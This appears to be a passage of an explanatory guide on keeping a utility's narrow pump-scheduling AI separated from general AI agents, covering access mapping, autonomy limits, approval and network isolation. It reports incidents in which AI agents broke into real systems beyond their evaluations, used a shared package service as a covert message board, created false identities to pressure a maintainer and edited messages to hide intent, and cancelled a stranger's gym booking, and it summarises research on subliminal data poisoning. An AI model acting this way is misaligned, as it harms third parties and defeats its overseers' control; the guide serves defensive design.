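In one of Anthropic's evaluations, such content reached systems outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry after wrongly concluding that the registry was part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security company's automated scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The model had no prior knowledge of the company, but it obtained credentials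 from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

A map of that company would have included an arrow from the public registry to the scanner, because reading the registry was the scanner's job. Anthropic believes the scanner treated the packages as safe to install. The company therefore lacked a boundary between material from strangers and its own credentials.

### Credentials and software flaws

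Some routes depend on a password or a flaw rather than permission. Suppose an operator once emailed a colleague the password to the pump model's server. The assistant reads email, so it could log in to the server, although the utility's access records would not show that it could. The engineer should draw such a connection as a dashed arrow and include it when searching for paths.

People have used routes like this against water systems for years, and neither of the two attacks described here required an AI system. Hammer describes the 2023 compromise of a pumping station controller near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

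General models can now exploit the same weaknesses without anyone telling them to attack a real organisation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, including the security company. The models used basic techniques against weak protections such as poor passwords. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

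The evaluations were meant to have no internet access, and Claude's instructions said there was none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests left the connection open. The models mostly mistook the real systems for parts of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and continued anyway, whereas an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for the open connection, but it explains less about why Opus 4.7 continued.

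Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further case as severe. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried eight times to leave the task, couldn't, and then attacked someone else's machine. An agent that can't give up a task may therefore use routes that it would otherwise have left alone.

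A diagram of how a system should work would have shown none of these connections. The engineer has to check the map against the real network, for example by trying to reach the internet from a machine that supposedly can't. Misconfiguration seems to be common even where stronger barriers hold. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a review of recent evaluations run inside the company's isolation software found various misconfigurations that models had used, but no case in which a model broke through the isolation to reach outside resources.

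### Code, training data and updates

A general model can shape a narrow tool before the owner installs it. The pump model's supplier might use a coding agent to write updates, or a language model to generate synthetic demand histories as extra training data. Neither would be connected to the utility's network, so the engineer should extend the map to the supplier's development tools and to any public software that the pump model relies on.

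The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw an agent attempt this route in July 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. If he had accepted it, the code could have reached every organisation that used the project.

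AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Some instructions also misled the agent into believing that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended method, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI found no resulting harm and cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

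A model might also do this deliberately to help other AI systems. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the risks that a model could leave hidden weaknesses in code for future models to use, or poison those models' training data. Anthropic is assessing possible risks here, not describing events that happened.

Poisoned training data need not look suspicious. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

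Harmful traits also passed to the student. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, training that also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They again kept only numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits.

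A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical parameters, and the teacher's parameters have since changed by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter, for whatever inputs the training uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step of size η, which moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's by reducing the squared error, changes the student's parameters by

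Δ_student = η JᵀJΔ.

To compare the direction of this change with that of the teacher's, take the inner product of the two:

Δ · Δ_student = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. The calculation covers only one small step from a shared starting point, while real training takes many steps.

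The need for a shared starting point also limits the danger. When Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and a student from different original models, the trait usually did not pass between them. A pump model that its supplier trained from scratch on meter readings is therefore unlikely to pick up a trait this way. The risk is more realistic if the supplier makes a narrow product by training a small language model on text that another copy of the same model wrote. The experiments used simple traits and artificial tasks, so they don't show whether something as complicated as a plan could pass between models.

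Ordinary errors in generated data have no such limit. If a language model generates demand histories that are too low on hot days, any pump model trained on them will learn to pump too little on those days.

### Services that separate systems share

Two systems with no direct connection can still influence each other through a third system that both use, which is how the largest incident of 2026 began.

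OpenAI runs many of its evaluations in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that restrict what a model can reach. Most of the agents in these sandboxes were supposed to have no contact with one another. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, which could itself download packages from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

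- On 12 May, an agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents came to use the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet through it.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused the service to fail. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but the managers in charge of the response didn't know that the board existed.
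- By 8 July, agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.
- On 10 July, an agent found publicly exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, agents broke into the platform's servers and obtained some private data.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to the activity, and two days later the company announced its part in the break-in.

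AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages. They estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face began when the platform's data-processing software read a malicious dataset. So the agents left OpenAI through a shared service and entered Hugging Face through untrusted content.

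The agents were looking for answers to their evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on the platform, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A map should therefore also include arrows between agents that can pass messages to each other.

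The outcome depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the tests. The company reports that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could make its model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation. It also estimates that its existing monitoring, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had seen earlier signs without acting on them. One team had noticed the message board in late May.

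Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure public German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were meant to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and techniques for getting around their restrictions.

The engineer at the utility should test every connection that supposedly runs only one way. The office assistant and the pump model might be on separate networks but download software from the same internal server, log in through the same service or save backups to the same disk. If the assistant can leave anything on one of these shared systems that the pump model later uses, the engineer should add an arrow to the map from the assistant to that system and another from that system to the pump model.

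### People who follow a general system's advice

A general system can reach a tool through a person who trusts the system. An operator might ask the office AI assistant whether tomorrow's pump schedule looks right, then change three settings at its suggestion. The operator's login is genuine and the pump model worked correctly, but the assistant chose those settings.

In AISI's evaluation, the agent trying to get its code into the open-source project created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files to other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run them. AISI had not seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way before. Every attempt failed, but AISI notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

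Most people who follow an assistant's advice face no such pressure. The assistant is helpful and usually right, which may make it harder to notice when it is wrong or has a purpose of its own. Researchers at Anthropic have described test cases in which a model steers a human coworker or coaches someone to act on its behalf. These tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs at work.

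The map should therefore include people, with an arrow to each person from every general system whose advice they use. A route through a careful operator gives the general system less control than a route through a file, because the operator can refuse. The engineer should not count on this if the operator cannot independently check the advice, for example against a separate reading of the tank levels.

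### Whether a general system has taken over a narrow AI or a plant

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a general system taking over a deployed narrow AI or an industrial plant on its own initiative.

The closest case comes from Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error with an analysis tool that a university offers to the public. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found a flaw in the university's server, ran its own commands there and completed the calculations. A general system took unauthorised control of the computer behind a specialised tool, but nothing in the account suggests that the tool was an AI system, or that the model was trying to do more than complete its calculations. The case of the security company's scanner is similar, except that the model did not choose its target.

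In the closest industrial case, people directed the AI. In January 2026, attackers entered the office network of a Mexican water utility and had Claude survey it. According to HeadTopics, Claude identified equipment that led to the water controls and a login screen with a single password. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the attackers failed to get into the controls. That article is mainly about simulated tests, which also did not show that models could pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction. In the late summer of 2026, attackers shut down generating units in Germany by sabotaging electrical substations, which Machine attributes to people.

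A utility also can't use these incidents to estimate how often an ordinary office assistant, such as one that summarises mail, would exceed its authority. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs in one set of tests, or about one in 23,500, and in ten of 122 in the other, or about one in twelve. The two sets used different tasks and different internet access, and the models in both had been asked to break into something.

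The incidents also do not show general systems seeking power over other machines. In its three July cases, Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. This is only partly reassuring, because a model trying to finish an ordinary task can use the same routes.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because victims often don't notice. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the break-ins. More cases have since come to light. On 16 October, Report's *AI agents hack systems of several companies in India* (2026) relayed a statement by India's cybersecurity agency that AI agents under test had broken into several Indian organisations and read confidential documents. The agency did not name the organisations. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended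 actions on US govt websites* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. Later records may therefore be more complete, but they would still omit absorption, because an owner who has approved every step has no incident to report.

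## Setting limits on what the tool may do by itself

Once the engineer has mapped the routes to the pump model, the utility can limit the systems along them. For each system, the utility sets its authority (which actions it can take at all) and its autonomy (which of those it can take without a person's agreement).

### Authority and autonomy as separate settings

A developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its model or its tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy. In the most restricted version, the user plans the research and the agent helps, for instance by suggesting search terms. In the freest version, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch the agent or switch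 it off.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", which they use to mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency in this sense is close to authority, and it depends largely on the agent's tools.

Suppose the utility worries that the office assistant will email the pump model's supplier to ask for a change to the code. It could prevent this by requiring an operator to approve each such email, or by setting the mail server to block all email from the assistant to the supplier. Approval works only if the operator reads the email. The server rule works at any hour and takes no one's time, but it also blocks useful messages. The utility should therefore start by removing any authority the job doesn't need, and save people's attention for the remaining actions.

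### Sorting actions by class and reversibility

A single autonomy level for a whole system is too coarse, because the same assistant might both read a tank level and delete a backup. The utility can instead sort actions into five classes: reading data, changing data or settings, sending messages to other people, spending money, and deleting.

The limits should also depend on whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated work, treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and what a rollback requires in practice. A manager's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to reverse. But a designer can often substitute an action that is easier to reverse. For example, the assistant could move old schedules to an archive, and an ordinary program could delete them after 30 days.

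Pump settings are a harder case. An operator can change a setting back in a second, but that helps only if they do it before the tank overflows. At the greatest net inflow, the operators have 50 minutes to correct a mistake if the tank is at 3.0 metres, but only 10 if it is at 4.2. The utility should count an action as reversible only if someone would notice the mistake in time to correct it.

The utility might settle on these levels:

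| Action | Class | Can the utility undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tank levels | Read | Nothing to undo | The system |
| Save a draft schedule | Write | Yes, by deleting the draft | The system |
| Apply a schedule to the pumps | Write | Only until a tank overflows | An operator approves it |
| Mail a notice to customers | Send | No | A clerk approves it |
| Order spare parts | Spend | Sometimes, for a fee | A manager approves it, within a cap |
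| Delete backups | Delete | No | A person does it; the system has no access |

Reading is riskier than the table shows. Mail from a stranger may contain a prompt injection, and a system that can both read private files and send mail can leak those files. An assistant that reads material from outside the utility should need approval even for minor actions in the other classes.

### Two scales of autonomy

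Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. ARC itself uses Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are based on the role left to the agent's user. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the program the model controls.

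| Rank | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Mitchell and colleagues: the model's control |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Its output doesn't affect what the program does next |
| Second | Collaborator: shares the planning and can take over the agent's work | It chooses between paths in the program |
| Third | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | It chooses a function and the inputs to that function |
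| Fourth | Approver: responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent | It decides which steps to take and when to stop |
| Highest | Observer: can only watch or use an emergency off-switch | It writes new code and runs it |

A system can rank low on one scale and high on the other. The pump model is at the bottom of the scale of Mitchell and colleagues because it only writes numbers to a file, but it is near the top of the other scale if the utility applies those numbers automatically. An assistant that writes and runs code but asks before every command ranks high on the scale of Mitchell and colleagues and low on the other. Neither scale measures consequences. For example, a program that only chooses between two paths has great authority if one of them opens every valve. The levels are therefore most useful when the utility assigns them to particular actions, as in the table above.

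Buyers should also check which scale a supplier is using. On one of the scales compiled in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "consultant" is an AI that responds only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the person, and the agent leads the work.

### Limits that don't depend on an approver

Some limits work even when nobody is paying attention, because ordinary software outside the AI system enforces them.

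A system without persistent memory starts each run with only what the utility gives it. It can't carry over a plan from the day before, and an instruction hidden in Monday's mail has no effect on Tuesday unless the system reads that mail again. The limit must cover every place where the system can store information and retrieve it later. OpenAI's agents got around their separation by using a package service as a message board. A system without memory also loses corrections between runs, so the operators have to put lasting ones into its configuration.

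An agent that can start other processes can get around many other limits. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may create sub-agents and pass work down chains that operators can't always see. Suppose the utility caps each agent at 20 actions but lets it start two more agents, and this repeats for three generations. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents, which can take 300 actions in total. Some may also keep running after an operator stops the original agent. The pump model doesn't need to start other processes, so its server can block it from doing so. Where an agent does need to start them, they should share its action cap and have no permissions that it lacks.

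A stolen credential is less useful to a thief if it expires quickly. If the pump model runs for half an hour each evening, the login service can issue a credential at six o'clock and cancel it at half past. A thief could then use it for at most half an hour instead of all year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using credentials that expire when the job is done and checking the agent's permissions again at every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up. An intruder who has taken over a scheduling add-on can then use the agent to reach functions for managing accounts. Short-lived credentials don't help if the intruder controls the service that issues them, or needs access for only a few seconds.

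Caps on actions and spending limit how much damage a system can do before someone notices. Capping the assistant at two runs of the pump model instead of 50 leaves it two schedules to choose from instead of 50. Spending needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, because 100 payments of $100 come to $10,000. A cap does little against an action that causes serious harm the first time.

A fixed time horizon limits how long a task can run and how far ahead the system plans. The pump model plans 24 hours ahead and stops. A system whose task ends tonight has less reason to do something that would only help it next month, although nobody can be sure that a general model will reason this way. When time runs out, the software should stop the task and pass the unfinished work to a person. In Anthropic's January incident, an agent that couldn't leave its task went on to attack someone else's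 machine.

Permissions should expire too, because they often outlast the reason for granting them. The utility might let the assistant restart the pump model at midday for 90 days, after which the permission lapses unless a named manager renews it. Before renewing it, the manager can check again what the assistant could make the pumps do. Expiry mainly protects against absorption, which happens through permissions that each made sense when they were granted.

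### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from Five Eyes countries advise organisations to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

Much of the guidance concerns high-impact actions, but it also matters for agents given low-risk work, because an agent can start with a harmless task and move on to a dangerous one. The agencies want controls that stop it from doing so by itself. In their example, an agent that installs security updates has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider isn't one of the privileged IT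 staff.

The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until someone has reviewed it. The agencies say explicitly that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. One reason, according to Feng and colleagues, is that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential.

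Other recommendations limit how an agent's power can grow. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges, and it should delegate work without prior approval only if the delegation expires at a set time and there is a record of who granted it. In uncertain situations, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. Organisations should give it more access and autonomy in stages, and take them back after failures. In a statement on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with lower-risk uses.

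The guidance gives no figures for how much any of these measures reduces risk, and its scenarios are invented. The agencies advise caution partly because methods for evaluating agents are still immature. Their advice is about agents built on language models, so it covers the office assistant but does not directly cover the utility's pump model.

### The gym-booking incident

In August 2026, Australian media reported an incident that shows how an apparently low-risk task can go wrong. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, a man was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes. The agent found it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first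 person's reservation, which moved the man up to third.

He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The booking software checked a user's identity when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the list but not put that person back.

Accounts differ on whether the man prompted the cancellation. The Next Web reports that it happened before he asked to move up, while the agent was testing what it could do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after his request. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the man had invited the result by asking for something no legitimate feature offered. That argument is weaker if the agent acted first. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird*, an entry listed under the user's name, dates the event to 30 April.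 The booking company told reporters that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and it has not confirmed the story.

If the account is accurate, the agent had more authority than its user knew. A flaw in the gym's software let it cancel other people's reservations. Nobody had given it permission to do this, and a list of its permissions would not have shown that it could. It also had enough autonomy to use the flaw without asking.

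In its statement on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions. But booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so a user applying this advice has to consider everything the agent could do with its access, including actions unrelated to the request.

One journalist now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to ordinary users and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This may help, but only if the agent recognises that an action is irreversible, and this one seems to have found out only afterwards. A small program between the agent and the gym would be more reliable. It could pass on only requests about the user's own bookings and hold every cancellation until the user confirmed it.

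### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed agent products and research, then considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to people. One reason is that errors build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Another reason is security. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for instance, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes new code may create a breach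 that they didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

They accept that autonomy has benefits, such as needing less guidance from the user, but see no clear benefit in full autonomy. Semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, seem to them a better trade-off. They argue that even a general AI system should remain under some human control, in response to the views that full autonomy would advance the study of intelligence and that very capable AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger.

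This is a reasoned review, and Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often the same agent causes harm at different levels of autonomy. Their argument also depends heavily on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run their own code, but one working inside a sandbox it can't leave still operates within constraints that someone else set. The argument is strongest against an agent whose authority has no firm limits.

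The usual objection to requiring approval for every step is that people lose much of the benefit of an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this prevents a developer from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers therefore switched off all permission checks, which left them with less protection than a more moderate design would have given. Anthropic later introduced "auto mode", in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check actions before they run.

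Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers who use this mode propose about 25% more code changes. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since the teams that chose auto mode may already have been more productive. More changes also don't necessarily mean more useful work. Feng and colleagues write that full autonomy might be justified if human intervention makes the results worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world.

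The reply is a good argument against approving every step, but Mitchell and colleagues don't require that. Both sides could accept an agent that works alone within fixed limits and stops for approval at a few important points. They would still disagree about which points are important and how firm the limits need to be.

### The cost of approving every setting

At the utility, the pump model produces 24 settings for each of eight sites. If an operator takes 90 seconds to approve each one, the daily work is

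8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 seconds, or 4.8 hours.

If the operator instead approves one daily plan per site, at five minutes each, the work takes

8 × 5 = 40 minutes.

The plan is probably the better check, even though it gives the operator only 12.5 seconds per setting, because whether a pump setting is safe depends on the settings before it. Suppose a tank stands at 3.0 metres and the model proposes three hours with a net inflow of 0.1 cubic metres a second. The water rises by 0.1 × 3,600 ÷ 500 = 0.72 metres an hour, to 3.72, then 4.44, then 5.16 metres. Each setting looks moderate, but together they overfill the tank, which an operator can spot at once on a graph of the whole day.

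Forty minutes a day still adds up to about 243 hours a year. The utility could reduce this by having the depth-checking program reject impossible plans before the operator sees them. It could also ask for approval only when a plan differs from a normal day's plan, but then nobody would look closely at a bad plan that seems normal.

### How much an approval is worth

An approval protects the utility only if the operator would have refused a bad plan. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, makes refusal less likely. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at a low level of autonomy, so keeping a person in charge does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, a related effect in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

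Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website hyrax.dev, which relays Anthropic's figures. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

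Anthropic published these results in support of its own product, and they concern programmers, so the rates may be quite different for pump operators. But if the operators' attention declined in the same way, approving each setting would be nearly worthless. At 90 seconds per approval, an operator would finish the first 50 in 75 minutes and still have 142 of the day's 192 to do. If the operator caught 17% of the dangerous settings in the first 50 approvals and 5% in the rest, the average would be about 8%. The operator would spend 4.8 hours a day on approvals and miss more than nine out of ten dangerous settings.

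People seem to read whole plans more carefully. Hyrax.dev reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This supports having people approve daily plans, but the figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, because they may reject a safe plan out of preference.

The classifier's result suggests that software should do more of the checking, but the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. A combination of checks can do better if they fail for different reasons. If a program catches 90% of bad plans and an operator catches half of the rest, only 5% get through. But if both rely on the same false demand file, the operator may catch almost none of the plans the program missed. The operator should therefore have information from another source, such as a separate reading of the tank levels. The people who exposed the false missile alarm had an independent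 source like this.

The utility can also measure how well its operators catch bad plans. Over three months, a supervisor might mix 20 deliberately bad plans in with the real ones, with a block that keeps the bad plans from reaching the pumps. If the operators reject 15, their detection rate is roughly 75%. A rate near zero would mean that the utility is in effect running the pump model without approval. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about risk assessments, that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

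Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could take advantage of the user's inattention and gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions. The utility can make this harder by having ordinary software, instead of the assistant, write the approval screen. The screen should show the exact action and its predicted effect on each tank. If nobody responds, the plan should lapse and the pumps should follow the conventional rule for starting and stopping. The utility in the first section did the reverse when it began to accept any schedule that nobody objected to within half an hour.

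### Raising and lowering the level

A utility may give a system more autonomy over time, but a long run of approved plans is weak evidence for doing so if the operators weren't reading them. The utility should also look at the deliberately bad plans, the corrections that operators made and the tank levels that followed. It can decide in advance when to reduce autonomy, for example by returning the pump model to the previous level after two serious corrections in three months.

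Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. In one test, the agent first works without help from a user. If it can't reach a set success rate, the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on until it can.

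This test measures how little help an agent needs to succeed, but it doesn't show whether the agent will wait for approval when it could carry on alone. The utility can check that by leaving an approval request unanswered overnight and seeing what the assistant does.

A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. The utility can adopt the same rule without waiting for an outside body. If the supplier replaces the pump model or adds a tool to it, the operators go back to approving every daily plan until the new version has passed the same tests.

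## Separating the tool from general systems in software and networks

Even if the pump model's authority is limited, the office assistant can still use that authority by calling the model or supplying its input. Security engineers faced this problem long before language models, and several of the remedies are decades old.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a program, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

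The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the customer and the licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

The obvious fixes did not solve the problem. Stopping the compiler from writing debugging output anywhere in SYSX would have blocked customers who might have had good reason to put files there. Protecting only the billing file would have left out the other sensitive files in SYSX and any added later. Tymshare then let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

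A narrow tool that a general agent calls is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the utility lets the assistant start the pump model and name a file for a report on the run. The pump model can write to the schedule folder because it saves its schedules there. The assistant has no access to that folder, but it mistakenly gives the name of tomorrow's approved schedule, and the pump model overwrites that schedule with its report. An auditor who checked each program's permissions separately would find nothing wrong.

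### Permissions that name one object

Hardy's answer was the capability, which combines a reference to one object with the right to use it. A program can get a capability only from a program that already holds it.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler, so the compiler wouldn't need to check file names. The Unix command shell opens files for "cat" this way, and a set of lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, applies the same method to the compiler.

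The utility can copy this arrangement. The pump model holds one capability to read tank levels and another to save a draft schedule. To get a report, the assistant opens a file in its own folder and passes the open file to the pump model. The assistant can't open the approved schedule for writing, so it can't give the pump model write access to that schedule by mistake.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He reports that his company's systems were usually smaller than comparable ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms, although he was describing his own product. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access lists.

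A capability controls which objects a program can use, but not what the program writes to them. If the assistant supplies the demand figures, the pump model will calculate a schedule from them and save it using its own legitimate capability. The utility therefore also has to control which values reach the model.

### Separate accounts and machines

The easiest form of separation is to run the pump model under its own account, with a password that no other program has. The assistant then can't use its own login to change the model's files. But two accounts on one computer share an operating system, and a flaw in it could expose both.

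A separate computer removes this dependence, but it doesn't help much if the two computers still share other services, as OpenAI's sandboxes did. The pump model's computer should have its own login service and backup disk. It doesn't need a download server if an engineer installs its few updates by hand.

Using separate computers limits which connections exist, but not what travels over them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes this point about sandboxes. A sandboxed program that is allowed to send mail can still put sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary.

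### One-way transfer

Some connections only need to carry data in one direction. Engineers can enforce this with a data diode, a link that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. In a fibre-optic diode, only the sending end has a light source, so no software flaw can make the receiving end transmit.

The utility could place a data diode between the pump network and everything else, so that data flows only out of the pump network. The pump model would receive tank levels, and the assistant could include them in its summary emails, but neither could send anything back over that link.

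The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so the pump network has to number and repeat its messages. The receiving computer should alert a person when a number is missing. Staff also can't correct anything from the office, so they have to use a console on the pump network.

A diode that points inwards stops information from leaking out of the pump network, but it lets in a false demand figure or a bad schedule as easily as a correct one. Schedules have to travel inwards, from the pump model to the console where an operator approves them, so this connection needs a check on the content.

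### A gateway that accepts only typed values

A typed gateway passes only values of a type that the designer fixed in advance, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100. The utility's gateway accepts exactly 24 such numbers for each site and rejects anything else. It should not repair a faulty message, because every repair rule adds cases that an engineer must check. It should also write a new message from the numbers it has read, instead of forwarding the original, so nothing hidden in the original gets through.

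An engineer can calculate the most that such a message could carry. A message that can take N different forms carries at most log₂N bits. Each setting has 101 possible values, so a day's settings for one site carry at most

24 × log₂101 ≈ 24 × 6.66 ≈ 160 bits.

If the utility only allows steps of ten, each setting has 11 possible values, and the maximum falls to

24 × log₂11 ≈ 24 × 3.46 ≈ 83 bits.

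A text field of 10 kilobytes, by contrast, carries up to 10,000 × 8 = 80,000 bits.

| Message | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
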